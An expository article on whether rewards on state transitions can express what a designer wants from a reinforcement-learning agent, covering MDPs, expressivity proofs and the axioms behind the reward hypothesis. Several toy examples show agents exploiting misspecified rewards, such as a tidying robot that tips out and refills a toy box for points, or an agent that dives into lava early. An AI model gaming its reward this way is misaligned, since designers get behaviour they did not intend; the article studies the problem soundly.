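# Whether a Reward on State Transitions Is Enough for an Agent to Learn Good Behaviour

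## Rewards on transitions, and four things "sufficient" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the program so that its rewards increase over many attempts. Because nobody has to show the program the right action, the method is attractive for tasks where people can recognise success but can't specify the actions that lead to it, such as playing backgammon, controlling a robot arm and, more recently, training language models.

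Designers usually use the reward to specify what they want such a system to do. Researchers have argued for two decades over whether one number per step is enough to get that behaviour. Some of the argument is substantive, and some is about the word "enough", which can mean at least four different things.

### A robot that collects cans

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, set out the usual formal model in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent chooses actions, and everything it can't change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors and battery and whatever computes the reward. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state.

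One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot collects nothing, someone has to rescue and recharge it, and the reward is −3. The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols, so suppose that a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. Suppose also that a search started on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and one started on a low battery drains it completely half the time.

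With a discount factor, explained below, this is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and the discount factor. A transition is a triple of a state s, the action a taken there, and the next state s'. In the transition (low, search, high), the battery dies and the rescuers recharge it, and the reward function R(s, a, s') gives −3. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

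A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One policy for the can robot is to search always; another is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. Comparing them takes some way of scoring the long run, and the usual score is the return: the sum of the rewards along one run, with each later reward multiplied once more by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can now is worth 1, a can one step later is worth 0.9, and a can ten steps later is worth about 0.35. One can at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy from a given state is its expected return from there, and the agent's objective is to find the policy π that makes this as large as possible:

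J(π) = E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

E_π is the average over the runs that π might produce, given the randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy.

Let V(high) and V(low) be the can robot's values at high and low battery under the policy that recharges. Recharging earns nothing and leads to a high battery, so V(low) = 0.9 × V(high). Searching on a high battery earns 2 and leaves the battery high or low with equal odds, so V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × (½V(high) + ½V(low)). The solution is V(high) ≈ 13.8. The same calculation for a robot that always searches gives 8.75, so recharging is much better despite the lost time.

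If γ is 0 instead, the robot's score counts only the next reward. On a low battery, that reward is 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and −0.5 on average for searching. The robot therefore waits, and because waiting doesn't charge the battery, it waits for ever. Changing the discount factor has changed the best policy even though the rewards are the same. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer is asking for, not just a technical setting.

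In practice the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from the rewards it receives. One family of methods estimates values. For every action in every state, the agent keeps an estimate of the return that follows. After each transition it moves that estimate towards the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state, and it comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives Q-learning as the standard case. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making the actions in a run more likely if the run went better than average and less likely if it went worse. Many systems combine the two. Either way, the reward changes estimates or probabilities during training. The finished policy is the result of those changes, and it runs just as well without the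 reward.

### State, action or transition

A reward function can assign reward to a state, R(s), to an action taken in a state, R(s, a), or to a whole transition, R(s, a, s'). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows all three forms but excludes rewards that depend on earlier history, so the rewards it considers are Markov.

R(s) is the most limited form. In a grid world from Sutton and Barto's chapter, an agent that tries to walk off the edge stays in its square and loses a point. Simply being in that square carries no penalty, so a reward on states alone can't penalise the attempt without also penalising the agent for being there. R(s, a) can, because it depends on both the square and the attempted move. R(s, a) is not enough for the can robot, because searching on a low battery sometimes ends in two cans and sometimes in a rescue, and only the successor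 state distinguishes these outcomes.

Still, R(s, a) can stand in for the full transition reward by averaging over what might happen. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the two-argument reward as this average:

R(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) × R(s, a, s'), summed over all successor states s'

An agent stands at the edge of a frozen river. If it crosses, it reaches the far bank with probability 0.9, for a reward of +10, and falls through with probability 0.1, for −50. The average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If R(s, a) = 4 for "cross the ice", every policy has exactly the value it had under the transition reward. This is because value is an average, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each crossing contributes 4 under either reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for the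 two-argument form on the related grounds that the agent can influence the world only through its actions, so a reward per action is the appropriate one to model when it decides.

Then the ice thins, and the odds become even. The transition reward still gives +10 for the far bank and −50 for the water, and with the new odds the average comes to −20. The stored 4 is out of date. It was a blend of how good each outcome is and how likely each outcome was, and nobody can separate the two again by looking at the number 4. If there is also a bridge, with a certain reward of 3, an agent that plans with the transition reward and the new odds takes the bridge, while an agent that plans with the stored 4 walks out onto the ice. (The transition reward isn't magic here. The agent still has to find out that the odds have changed and work out its values afresh.)

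Averaging also loses information that matters when the designer cares about risk. A crossing that earns 4 on average looks the same as one that always earns 4, even though one in ten of the first kind ends in the water. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016) studies objectives that depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. It treats each transition as a state of a larger process, so that the reward can be assigned to states without changing the distribution of total reward.

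So when the environment is fixed and the objective is an average, choosing between R(s, a) and R(s, a, s') doesn't change which policy is best. The transition form is the fair one to test because it is the most informative of the three, and the other two can't do anything that it can't.

### What the designer wants

"Good behaviour" here means behaviour that the designer wants, where the designer is the person or group who supplies the reward. If it meant behaviour that earns a high return, the reward would be sufficient by definition.

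Abel and colleagues distinguish the task from the reward signal that conveys it, using a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice starts with a task in mind, then writes a reward function, and perhaps picks a discount factor, to get Bob to do it. Bob receives the reward signal but not the task itself, and Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can ever represent.

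In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while it is showing no improvement. Two different problems could explain this, and they look the same to the designer. The robot may never have found the exit, so that every run has scored zero, in which case it needs some way of getting there at all. Or it may escape every time and collect the same +1 after an hour as after a minute, so that it already earns the maximum reward and has no reason to escape faster. That problem calls for a different reward, such as the −1 for every step before escape that they mention elsewhere in the chapter.

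So it helps to ask four questions separately.

1. Can any reward on transitions express the task?
2. Does the reward that the designer actually wrote match the task?
3. Can the agent learn the behaviour from that reward in a feasible amount of experience?
4. Does the behaviour it learned hold up in situations that training didn't cover?

A robot whose job is to tidy a room can fail on any one of these with the rest in order.

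Say the designer wants every object back where it stood at breakfast. The robot has a memory and could do this. But the state in the designer's model records only where things are now, and the reward depends only on the latest transition. On Monday, moving the mug to the left-hand shelf is right. On Tuesday the identical move is wrong, and any reward of this kind has to give both moves the same number. The task is beyond expression. (Strictly, the reward the designer wrote can't match the task either, but no amount of redrafting would help. The cure is to put breakfast into the state.)

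Putting all the toys in the toy box is an easier request, and a reward on transitions can express it. Suppose the designer gives +1 for each toy that goes into the box. The robot learns to tip the box out and refill it repeatedly. It learns this quickly and would do it in any room; the only fault is that the reward doesn't match the task. Subtracting a point for each toy that comes out would have fixed this, but a reward for household tasks can go wrong in many other ways. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Littman and others about how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

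A reward can also be exactly right but useless to an untrained agent. Suppose the robot gets 1 when all twenty toys are in the box, which ends the run, and 0 until then. An untrained robot moves more or less at random. Even if each toy independently ended up in the box half the time, all twenty would be there together only about once in a million runs. At five minutes a run, the first reward would take about ten years to arrive. Every run before that scores zero, so the rewards provide no basis for favouring the better runs in training.

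Finally, suppose that training succeeds and the robot fills the box every time. But the box stood next to the door in all the training rooms, and the robot learned to carry toys to the door. In a house where the box is under the window, it piles the toys by the door. The reward function would correctly give that pile a zero, but it is no longer computed once training is over.

Designers can't always repair these faults one at a time. Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey what the designer wants done and leave out how to do it, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. People ignore that advice because of cases like the robot with the ten-year wait. Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, describe two roles for reward, which are to define the task and to provide breadcrumbs, or rewards along the way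 that make the task learnable. A point per toy is a breadcrumb, but it also led the robot to go back and empty the box.

### The reward hypothesis

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that a reward can express what we want an agent to do. Sutton stated this assumption in 2004, and it is now called the reward hypothesis. He claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the wording to him and also cites a 2017 statement of it by the computer scientist Michael Littman. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions that have shaped the field. The reward hypothesis differs from the later "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver and colleagues (2021), which holds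 that maximising reward gives rise to intelligence and its abilities.

Someone could accept Sutton's hypothesis and still expect the tidying robot to tip out the toy box, because a suitable reward can exist even if the designer hasn't written it or an agent couldn't learn from it. The hypothesis also allows the reward to depend on more than the latest transition. Abel and colleagues proved that if the reward can depend only on that transition, some tasks have no suitable reward function.

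## Which tasks a reward on transitions can express

For any deterministic policy, meaning a rule that picks one action in each state, there is a reward on transitions that makes it optimal. The reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 whenever it takes any other. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, and no policy can receive more.

This settles very little, because the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward. In chess, that would take a table of the best move in every position, and a designer who had that table wouldn't need a learning agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question "rather trivial" if a task is just a single policy.

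They also point out that learners in complex environments rarely reach the optimal policy. The reward therefore has to rank imperfect policies sensibly too. The 1-or-0 reward ranks them by how often they depart from the rule, regardless of how much harm each departure does. Suppose one delivery robot spends its first ten steps in a parallel corridor, departing from the rule at each step, and arrives a little late. Another turns into the stairwell on its first step, falls, and lies at the bottom, where the rule's entry is "stay still". With a discount factor of 0.9, the late robot loses about 6.5 points and the fallen robot loses 1.

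### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice, the designer in their thought experiment, ask for more than one best policy. They consider three kinds of task.

The simplest kind of task is a set of acceptable policies. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) give the example of reaching a goal in under ten steps on average. A reward expresses the set if all acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

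Alice can instead rank policies. For example, she might most prefer that the agent reach the goal in five steps, then within ten, and otherwise not try. The ranking can be partial, meaning that some pairs of policies are left uncompared. She can also rank trajectories, which are individual runs of a fixed length. She might ask the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty. The reward must then give higher returns to the runs she ranks higher.

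All of this applies to a finite environment with a fixed discount factor, and it doesn't cover how long Bob, the learning agent, would take to learn the task.

Abel and colleagues proved that for each of the three kinds there is some environment, and some task in it, that no Markov reward expresses. (Two of them later put it more strongly. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the result as holding in any finite environment. That can't be quite right. With only one state, a policy is just an action, and paying 1 for each acceptable action expresses any set Alice likes.)

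### Different music in each hall

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, suppose a robot patrols a museum with two halls, a lobby and a gallery. In each hall it plays either piano or strings, and at every step it moves to the other hall whatever it plays. Alice wants the two halls to have different music and doesn't mind which gets which. The state records only which hall the robot is in.

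Say the robot starts in the lobby and the discount factor is 0.9. Its visits to the lobby have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26, and its visits to the gallery have a total weight of about 4.74. The music doesn't affect the robot's movements, so these weights are the same for every policy. Write V(piano, strings) for the value of playing piano in the lobby and strings in the gallery. Then

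V(piano, strings) = 5.26 × R(lobby, piano) + 4.74 × R(gallery, strings)

V(strings, piano) = 5.26 × R(lobby, strings) + 4.74 × R(gallery, piano)

Add these two acceptable policies together and the total contains each of the four rewards once, with its weight. Now add V(piano, piano) and V(strings, strings), the two policies Alice rejects. The total contains the same four rewards with the same weights, so the sums are equal:

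V(piano, strings) + V(strings, piano) = V(piano, piano) + V(strings, strings)

Suppose both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, M. Then the values of the two rejected policies also add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both must equal M. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the rejected ones optimal too. The looser version, which requires only that each acceptable policy have a higher value than each rejected one, also fails because the two sums would then differ. Letting the reward depend on the successor state doesn't help, since the next hall is always the other one.

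Abel and colleagues show that the task stays inexpressible for any discount factor or transition probabilities. The example also covers the other two kinds of task, because a set of acceptable policies is a simple ordering of policies, and the returns of two-step runs cancel in the same way.

An obvious reply is that Alice should just pick one. She can pay 1 for piano in the lobby and 1 for strings in the gallery, and Bob will learn something she likes. For many purposes that is good enough. But look at how this reward ranks the four policies:

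| Lobby | Gallery | Value | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | Strings | 10 | Yes |
| Piano | Piano | 5.26 | No |
| Strings | Strings | 4.74 | No |
| Strings | Piano | 0 | Yes |

Strings in the lobby and piano in the gallery, an arrangement Alice would like just as much, gets the lowest return. A learner that already had this arrangement would raise its return by switching to strings everywhere, and if learning stopped there, training would have turned a good policy into a bad one.

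If we plot each policy by the discounted time it spends playing strings in the lobby and in the gallery, the four policies form the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. A policy's value is a weighted sum of its coordinates, with weights set by the reward. A cut-off in value is therefore a straight line across the plot, and no straight line separates opposite corners from the other two. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved more generally that one reward with a cut-off can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups (the smallest shapes without dents that contain them) don't overlap.

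Miura also shows that adding a second reward makes more tasks expressible. In the museum, one reward could be +1 for each step of strings and the second −1. If the first must total at least 2 and the second at least −8, only policies with between 2 and 8 units of strings pass. This admits the two mixed policies, at about 5 each, and rejects the uniform ones, at 0 and 10. It captures Alice's request exactly, but Bob now has to meet thresholds instead of maximising a single sum. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that putting safety strictly above everything else also requires a pair of rewards, compared in order.

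*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 notations for specifying an agent's objective. It proves that several, including reward machines (rewards with a small built-in memory) and a logic for statements about time, can each express a task that the others can't.

### Menus of actions

"Always move in the same direction" sounds like a natural instruction for a robot on a grid. Four policies satisfy it: always moving up, down, left or right. If a reward makes all four policies best from every square, then every direction is best in every square, so a robot that moves at random earns just as much reward.

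In a plain-language account of their work, Abel and colleagues describe a robot that should go all the way round a ring of squares surrounding an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The two acceptable policies pass through the same squares in opposite directions, so a reward that makes both policies optimal must make both directions optimal in every square. A robot that steps back and forth between two squares forever is then optimal too. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and the state doesn't include that information.

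Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for a set of policies to be the whole set of optimal policies under some reward, where "optimal" must mean best from every state. Each state must have a list of allowed actions, and the set must contain exactly the policies that choose only allowed actions. This condition is sufficient because a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. It is also necessary, because whether an action is best in a state depends on the best return available afterwards, which is the same for every optimal policy. So a reward can allow piano or strings in the lobby, and piano or strings in the gallery, but it can't make the choice in the gallery depend on the choice in the lobby.

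Even in the museum, only 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of the four policies are expressible, because each of the two halls can allow piano, strings or both (3 × 3 = 9). The looser version adds the four sets that exclude just one policy, for a total of 13. It still can't express "different music" or "the same music".

The condition also excludes tasks that require randomness. No reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because all three moves would have to be optimal, and then always playing rock would be optimal too.

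### Behaviour in places the agent never goes

Reward fails for a different reason in the other counterexample from Abel and colleagues. A robot starts on the ground floor, where it can stay or climb the stairs. Upstairs, it can come back down or go out onto a crumbling balcony. Alice accepts only the policy of staying on the ground floor and coming back down if the robot is ever upstairs. A second policy also stays on the ground floor but would go out onto the balcony if the robot were upstairs. Neither policy ever climbs the stairs, so the two have identical runs and values from the start state. A reward can make Alice's policy optimal, as the easy result shows, but no reward can make it the only optimal one.

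This objection to reward seems much weaker than the museum task. Miura treats such cases as degenerate and sets them aside. Alice could also require a policy to be best from every state, including upstairs, and then a penalty for the balcony would be enough. The museum task can't be expressed with a reward even under that stricter test. If the robot has a small chance of ending up on the stairs by accident, the penalty affects its value from the start state, but only in proportion to that chance.

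### Finding a reward, or proving there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact used in the museum, that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights come from the environment and the policy, so the conditions on the unknown rewards are linear, and a standard method called linear programming can solve them. For a set of acceptable policies it works like this:

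1. For each acceptable policy, compute the discounted time it spends on each action in each state.
2. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, and compute the same quantities. These policies are called the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and every fringe policy to fall short of them by at least a margin ε.
4. Choose the rewards, within fixed bounds, that make ε as large as possible. If ε comes out above zero, the rewards express the task. Otherwise no reward does.

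In the museum example, the fringe is the two policies that play the same music in both halls. Because the sums are equal, ε must be zero.

The algorithm needs to check only the fringe, which for a single acceptable policy with ten states and four actions contains just 30 of the more than a million deterministic policies. This is enough because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without its value ever falling. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, an agent starting from an acceptable policy would have to pass through the fringe to reach it, and its value would fall. So the optimal policy is acceptable. An agent starting from any unacceptable policy must then pass through the fringe to reach the optimal one, so the unacceptable policy's value is no higher than that of some fringe policy, and therefore lower than that of every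 acceptable policy.

Orderings translate more directly, into one linear condition for each comparison that Alice makes. In all three cases the running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, provided that rewards can be any real number. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, the problem for orderings of policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to an existing reward that steers an agent away from forbidden actions while it still does well on the original reward. They prove that finding even an approximately smallest change is also NP-hard.

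In practice, the algorithm's inputs are a bigger obstacle than its running time. Alice has to supply the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, and if she had both, she could simply install one of the policies. The algorithm looks more useful as a diagnostic. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using it to find out when the state leaves out something the task needs. If the algorithm found that no reward exists for the museum task, Alice would know to add the music in the last hall to the state.

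### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she has a finite list of candidates with the same states and actions, she can put the conditions from all of them into one linear program. But Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even though no single reward works in all of them.

The proof uses two environments, which we can picture as two buildings. In each, the agent starts at random in room 1 or room 2, and Alice wants it to press button A in room 1 and button B in room 2. In the first building, A keeps the agent where it is and B moves it to the other room, so the behaviour Alice wants leads to room 1. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped, so the same behaviour leads to room 2. If rewards depend only on the state, room 1 must have the higher reward in the first building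 and room 2 must have it in the second.

That result is about R(s), the weakest form of reward. A reward of 1 for A in room 1 and for B in room 2 works in both buildings. The authors say only that they suspect similar cases exist for rewards on actions and on transitions.

The museum provides such a case for orderings of policies. Suppose Alice thinks that piano only in the lobby is as good as piano only in the gallery, and that either is better than no piano. Let p be the extra reward for piano over strings in the lobby, and q the extra reward in the gallery. If the robot starts its day in the lobby, the tie requires 5.26p = 4.74q, so p must equal 0.9q. If it starts in the gallery, the weights swap and q must equal 0.9p. Either condition can be met alone, but together they give p = 0.81p, so p and q must both be zero, which contradicts Alice's preference for piano over no piano. A reward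 on the full transition does not help, because each hall always leads to the other.

Some ordinary instructions depend more obviously on the environment, such as Skalse and Abate's example, "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest. No single reward does this in every environment, because a doorway that lets a robot return in one building may lock behind it in another. They argue that tailoring the reward to each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to let people specify tasks for environments they don't fully know.

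Designers can get some of this back by asking for less. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, study tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid. They count a policy as bad only if another policy dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as likely to have reached the goal by every time step, no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and strictly better somewhere. Their simplest rule uses three rewards, for obstacles, goals and everywhere else, with the goal and the obstacles ending the run:

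obstacle reward < (ordinary reward) / (1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the value of wandering through ordinary states forever. Any reward that satisfies the rule leads to an undominated policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. The drawback is that Alice can't say how much extra risk she would accept to reach the goal sooner.

Putting the three rewards in the right order isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,000 random rewards on a small textbook grid, all with lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. One of these gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering for ever is worth −9, so the agent does better by falling into the lava early.

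### How often small tasks are inexpressible

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random tasks to test how common inexpressible tasks are, which a few counterexamples can't show. Each data point came from 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in an environment with four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. Each set contained two policies, except when they were varying the set size. They varied six things in turn, including the number of states, the number of actions and the randomness of the transitions.

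In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets were expressible under the looser version, where acceptable policies may differ in value, than under the strict one. Larger sets were expressible less often. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were also expressible less often, which the authors call perhaps the most striking trend. This happens because a reward that makes two policies optimal from every state also makes every combination of their actions optimal. If the two policies differ in one state, the only combinations are the policies themselves. If they differ in four states, there are 16 combinations, and the reward makes all of them optimal, including any that are unacceptable.

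The authors take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived cases. That is fair, but people don't choose their tasks by drawing policies at random. If a designer wants a package delivered, the acceptable policies usually have a lot in common, so we can't infer from the experiment how often someone with a real task would run into the problem. The authors also warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

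Their second experiment trained an agent with a reward the algorithm designed. It used the same textbook grid, four squares by three, with a wall, a goal and a square of fire. The usual reward for this grid is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. On 35% of moves, the agent slips sideways. Alice's set contained two very cautious policies. In squares next to the fire, they choose a move at right angles to the useful one and wait for a slip to carry the agent forward.

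The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning for 250 episodes of ten steps each and repeated the experiment 50 times with each reward. They measured how closely the learned policy matched the nearer of the two cautious ones. The match quickly became perfect with the designed reward but levelled off slightly short of perfect with the usual one.

Faster learning under the designed reward isn't much of an achievement, since the algorithm that designed it was given Alice's two policies. The remaining gap is more interesting because it reflects a difference in caution. The usual reward encodes the task of reaching the goal and staying out of the fire, and it also fixes how much risk of fire is worth taking to reach the goal sooner. Alice's policies are more cautious than that. The two rewards therefore describe different tasks, and the paper doesn't present either as better.

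## What a goal must satisfy to be written as a reward

The counterexamples in the last section start from policies in a particular environment, whereas Bowling and colleagues start from what the designer would like to happen. They prove that a reward on transitions can express a goal of this kind if and only if the goal satisfies five conditions, or axioms. Anyone who thinks that reward cannot express some goal can therefore look for the axiom that goal breaks, and then decide whether the problem lies with the goal or the axiom.

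### Goals as preferences over histories

A history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving taxi runs between an airport and a university. Its history might record that it picked up a passenger, took the motorway and arrived in twenty minutes. Because traffic is partly random, a policy produces a distribution over histories, in which each possible history has some probability. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between such distributions.

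The environment doesn't appear in this definition. It limits which distributions the taxi can bring about, but the designer has preferences about the others as well. This avoids a problem from the last section, where a reward that worked in one building could fail in another. If a reward matches the designer's preferences over histories, it ranks policies correctly in any environment. (The definition also leaves out goals about what the agent could have done, since a history records only what it did.)

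Two more assumptions link histories to policies. First, one policy is better than another if the designer prefers the histories it produces at every length beyond some point. For example, a policy that has a taxi charge its battery at the start of the day may do worse for the first hour, but it is the better policy if it does better from then on. Second, a reward expresses the goal if ranking policies by expected discounted reward gives the same order.

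### Four axioms about gambles

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s, they worked out the conditions under which someone choosing between gambles acts as if maximising average utility.

1. Completeness: given any two distributions, the designer prefers one or likes them equally. Asked about a fast, jerky ride and a slow, smooth one, the designer may answer "I don't mind" but can't decline to answer.
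2. Transitivity: if the designer prefers a fast ride to a cheap one and a cheap ride to a smooth one, they prefer the fast ride to the smooth one.
3. Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which is better. If the motorway is better than the coast road, then "motorway if the passenger turns up, otherwise go home" is better than "coast road if the passenger turns up, otherwise go home", whatever the chance of a passenger.
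4. Continuity: there is always a break-even gamble. Suppose arriving on time is better than arriving late, which is better than crashing. Then at some probability of a crash, perhaps a minute one, a gamble between arriving on time and crashing is exactly as good as certainly arriving late.

A goal satisfies these four axioms exactly when some utility function u assigns each history a number so that the designer always prefers the distribution with the higher average utility. These numbers come from the break-even gambles. Suppose arriving on time has utility 1 and crashing has utility 0. If the designer would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to avoid being late, then arriving late has utility 0.999999.

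We already have a reward at this point. After each transition t, pay the agent the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far and h·t is that history with t added at the end. If the empty history has a utility of zero, the changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward also maximises expected utility. This works even for the museum robot, which had to play different music in the lobby and the gallery. After piano in the lobby, the reward in the gallery is 1 for strings and 0 for piano, and after strings in the lobby these rewards are swapped.

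The museum reward requires memory of only the previous hall, but in general r(t; h) depends on the entire history, so whoever computes it must remember that whole history. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute the reward.

### The fifth axiom

To get a reward that depends only on the latest transition, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two distributions over histories, and let t·A mean that transition t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires each t to have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that the preference between t·A and t·B is always γ(t) times as strong as the preference between A and B. If γ(t) is 0.9 for a wait at a red light, every preference about the rest of the journey is 0.9 times as strong when the wait comes first.

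"Strength of preference" sounds as if it presupposes the numbers we are trying to derive, but we can define it with gambles. The designer has to be indifferent between these two:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, each gamble gives the taxi an even chance of A or B, with a red light before one of them. The gambles differ only in which outcome the light delays, so under the axiom the designer doesn't mind which one it is, even if one outcome is much better than the other. When γ(t) is smaller, the delayed outcome is more likely, to make up for the delay.

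The formula for reward follows in a few lines. Let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history, with utility 0. The two gambles must have the same average utility. Multiply both averages by 1 + γ(t), write r(t) for the utility of t on its own, and what remains is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

So the utility of a history is the reward for its first transition plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this formula repeatedly to the rest gives a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends on one transition. The proof also shows the converse, that such a reward implies the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

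Here the discount can vary by transition, and the usual single discount factor is a special case. The discount can be 0 for a crash that ends the run, so that nothing afterwards counts, and 1 where delay doesn't matter. We can work it out from preferences. If one completed trip is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the discount for a trip is 0.9, because 1.9 = 1 + 0.9 × 1. Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from the designer's comparisons, finding each break-even gamble by repeated halving. Unlike the linear program in the last section, the algorithm doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities, but it does need a designer who can say whether a one-in-a-million chance of a crash is better or worse than being late.

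The fifth axiom mostly requires that the past never change what the designer wants next. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses an earlier condition for this, called memorylessness: the designer prefers A to B exactly when they prefer t·A to t·B. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom except that it allows discounts above 1.

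### The museum and the balcony again

The museum task violates the fifth axiom. Alice, its designer, prefers strings in the gallery after piano in the lobby, so under the formula strings in the gallery must have a higher utility than piano there. But she prefers piano in the gallery after strings in the lobby, which requires the opposite. A discount that varies by transition doesn't help, because γ(t) can shrink a preference but can't reverse it. However, Bowling and colleagues allow the histories to be the designer's own records, which may contain more than the agent observes. If each entry also notes the music in the previous hall, the conflict disappears.

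In the other counterexample, Alice wants the robot to stay on the ground floor and, if it were ever upstairs, to keep off the crumbling balcony. The two policies she wants to tell apart both stay on the ground floor for ever, so they produce identical histories. If a goal is a preference about what happens, she can't prefer one to the other, and the counterexample breaks the assumption that links policies to histories rather than the axioms.

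Alice cares what the robot would do upstairs, so she may feel that this dodges her request. But her preferences also cover histories in which the robot goes out onto the balcony, and a reward that matches her preferences will penalise those histories.

### Values that resist comparison

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan warn that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces their goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not that is appropriate. Their main worry is completeness. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be "greater" than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may also be comparable only in some respect, as may a walk on the beach and breakfast.

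Indifference doesn't cover such cases. If the walk and the breakfast were equally good, the walk plus a coin found in the sand would be better than the breakfast. So someone who still can't choose after hearing about the coin isn't indifferent between them.

Any reward gives every history a value, so it ranks every pair of histories. It may match all the comparisons the designer has made and add others the designer never considered. Suppose the taxi's designer has no view on how many minutes of a passenger's time are worth one scratched bumper. The reward will still contain an exchange rate between them, and the taxi will act on it. This seems hard to avoid, because the taxi has to pick a lane. But the designer should know that the rate is there, since it may come from a number chosen only for convenience.

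Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness fails for living things because evolution keeps producing organisms in separate niches, and there is no common scale for judging whether grass is better than grasshoppers. That may well be true of evolution, but it tells us little about a designer with a task in mind. They say they aren't contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

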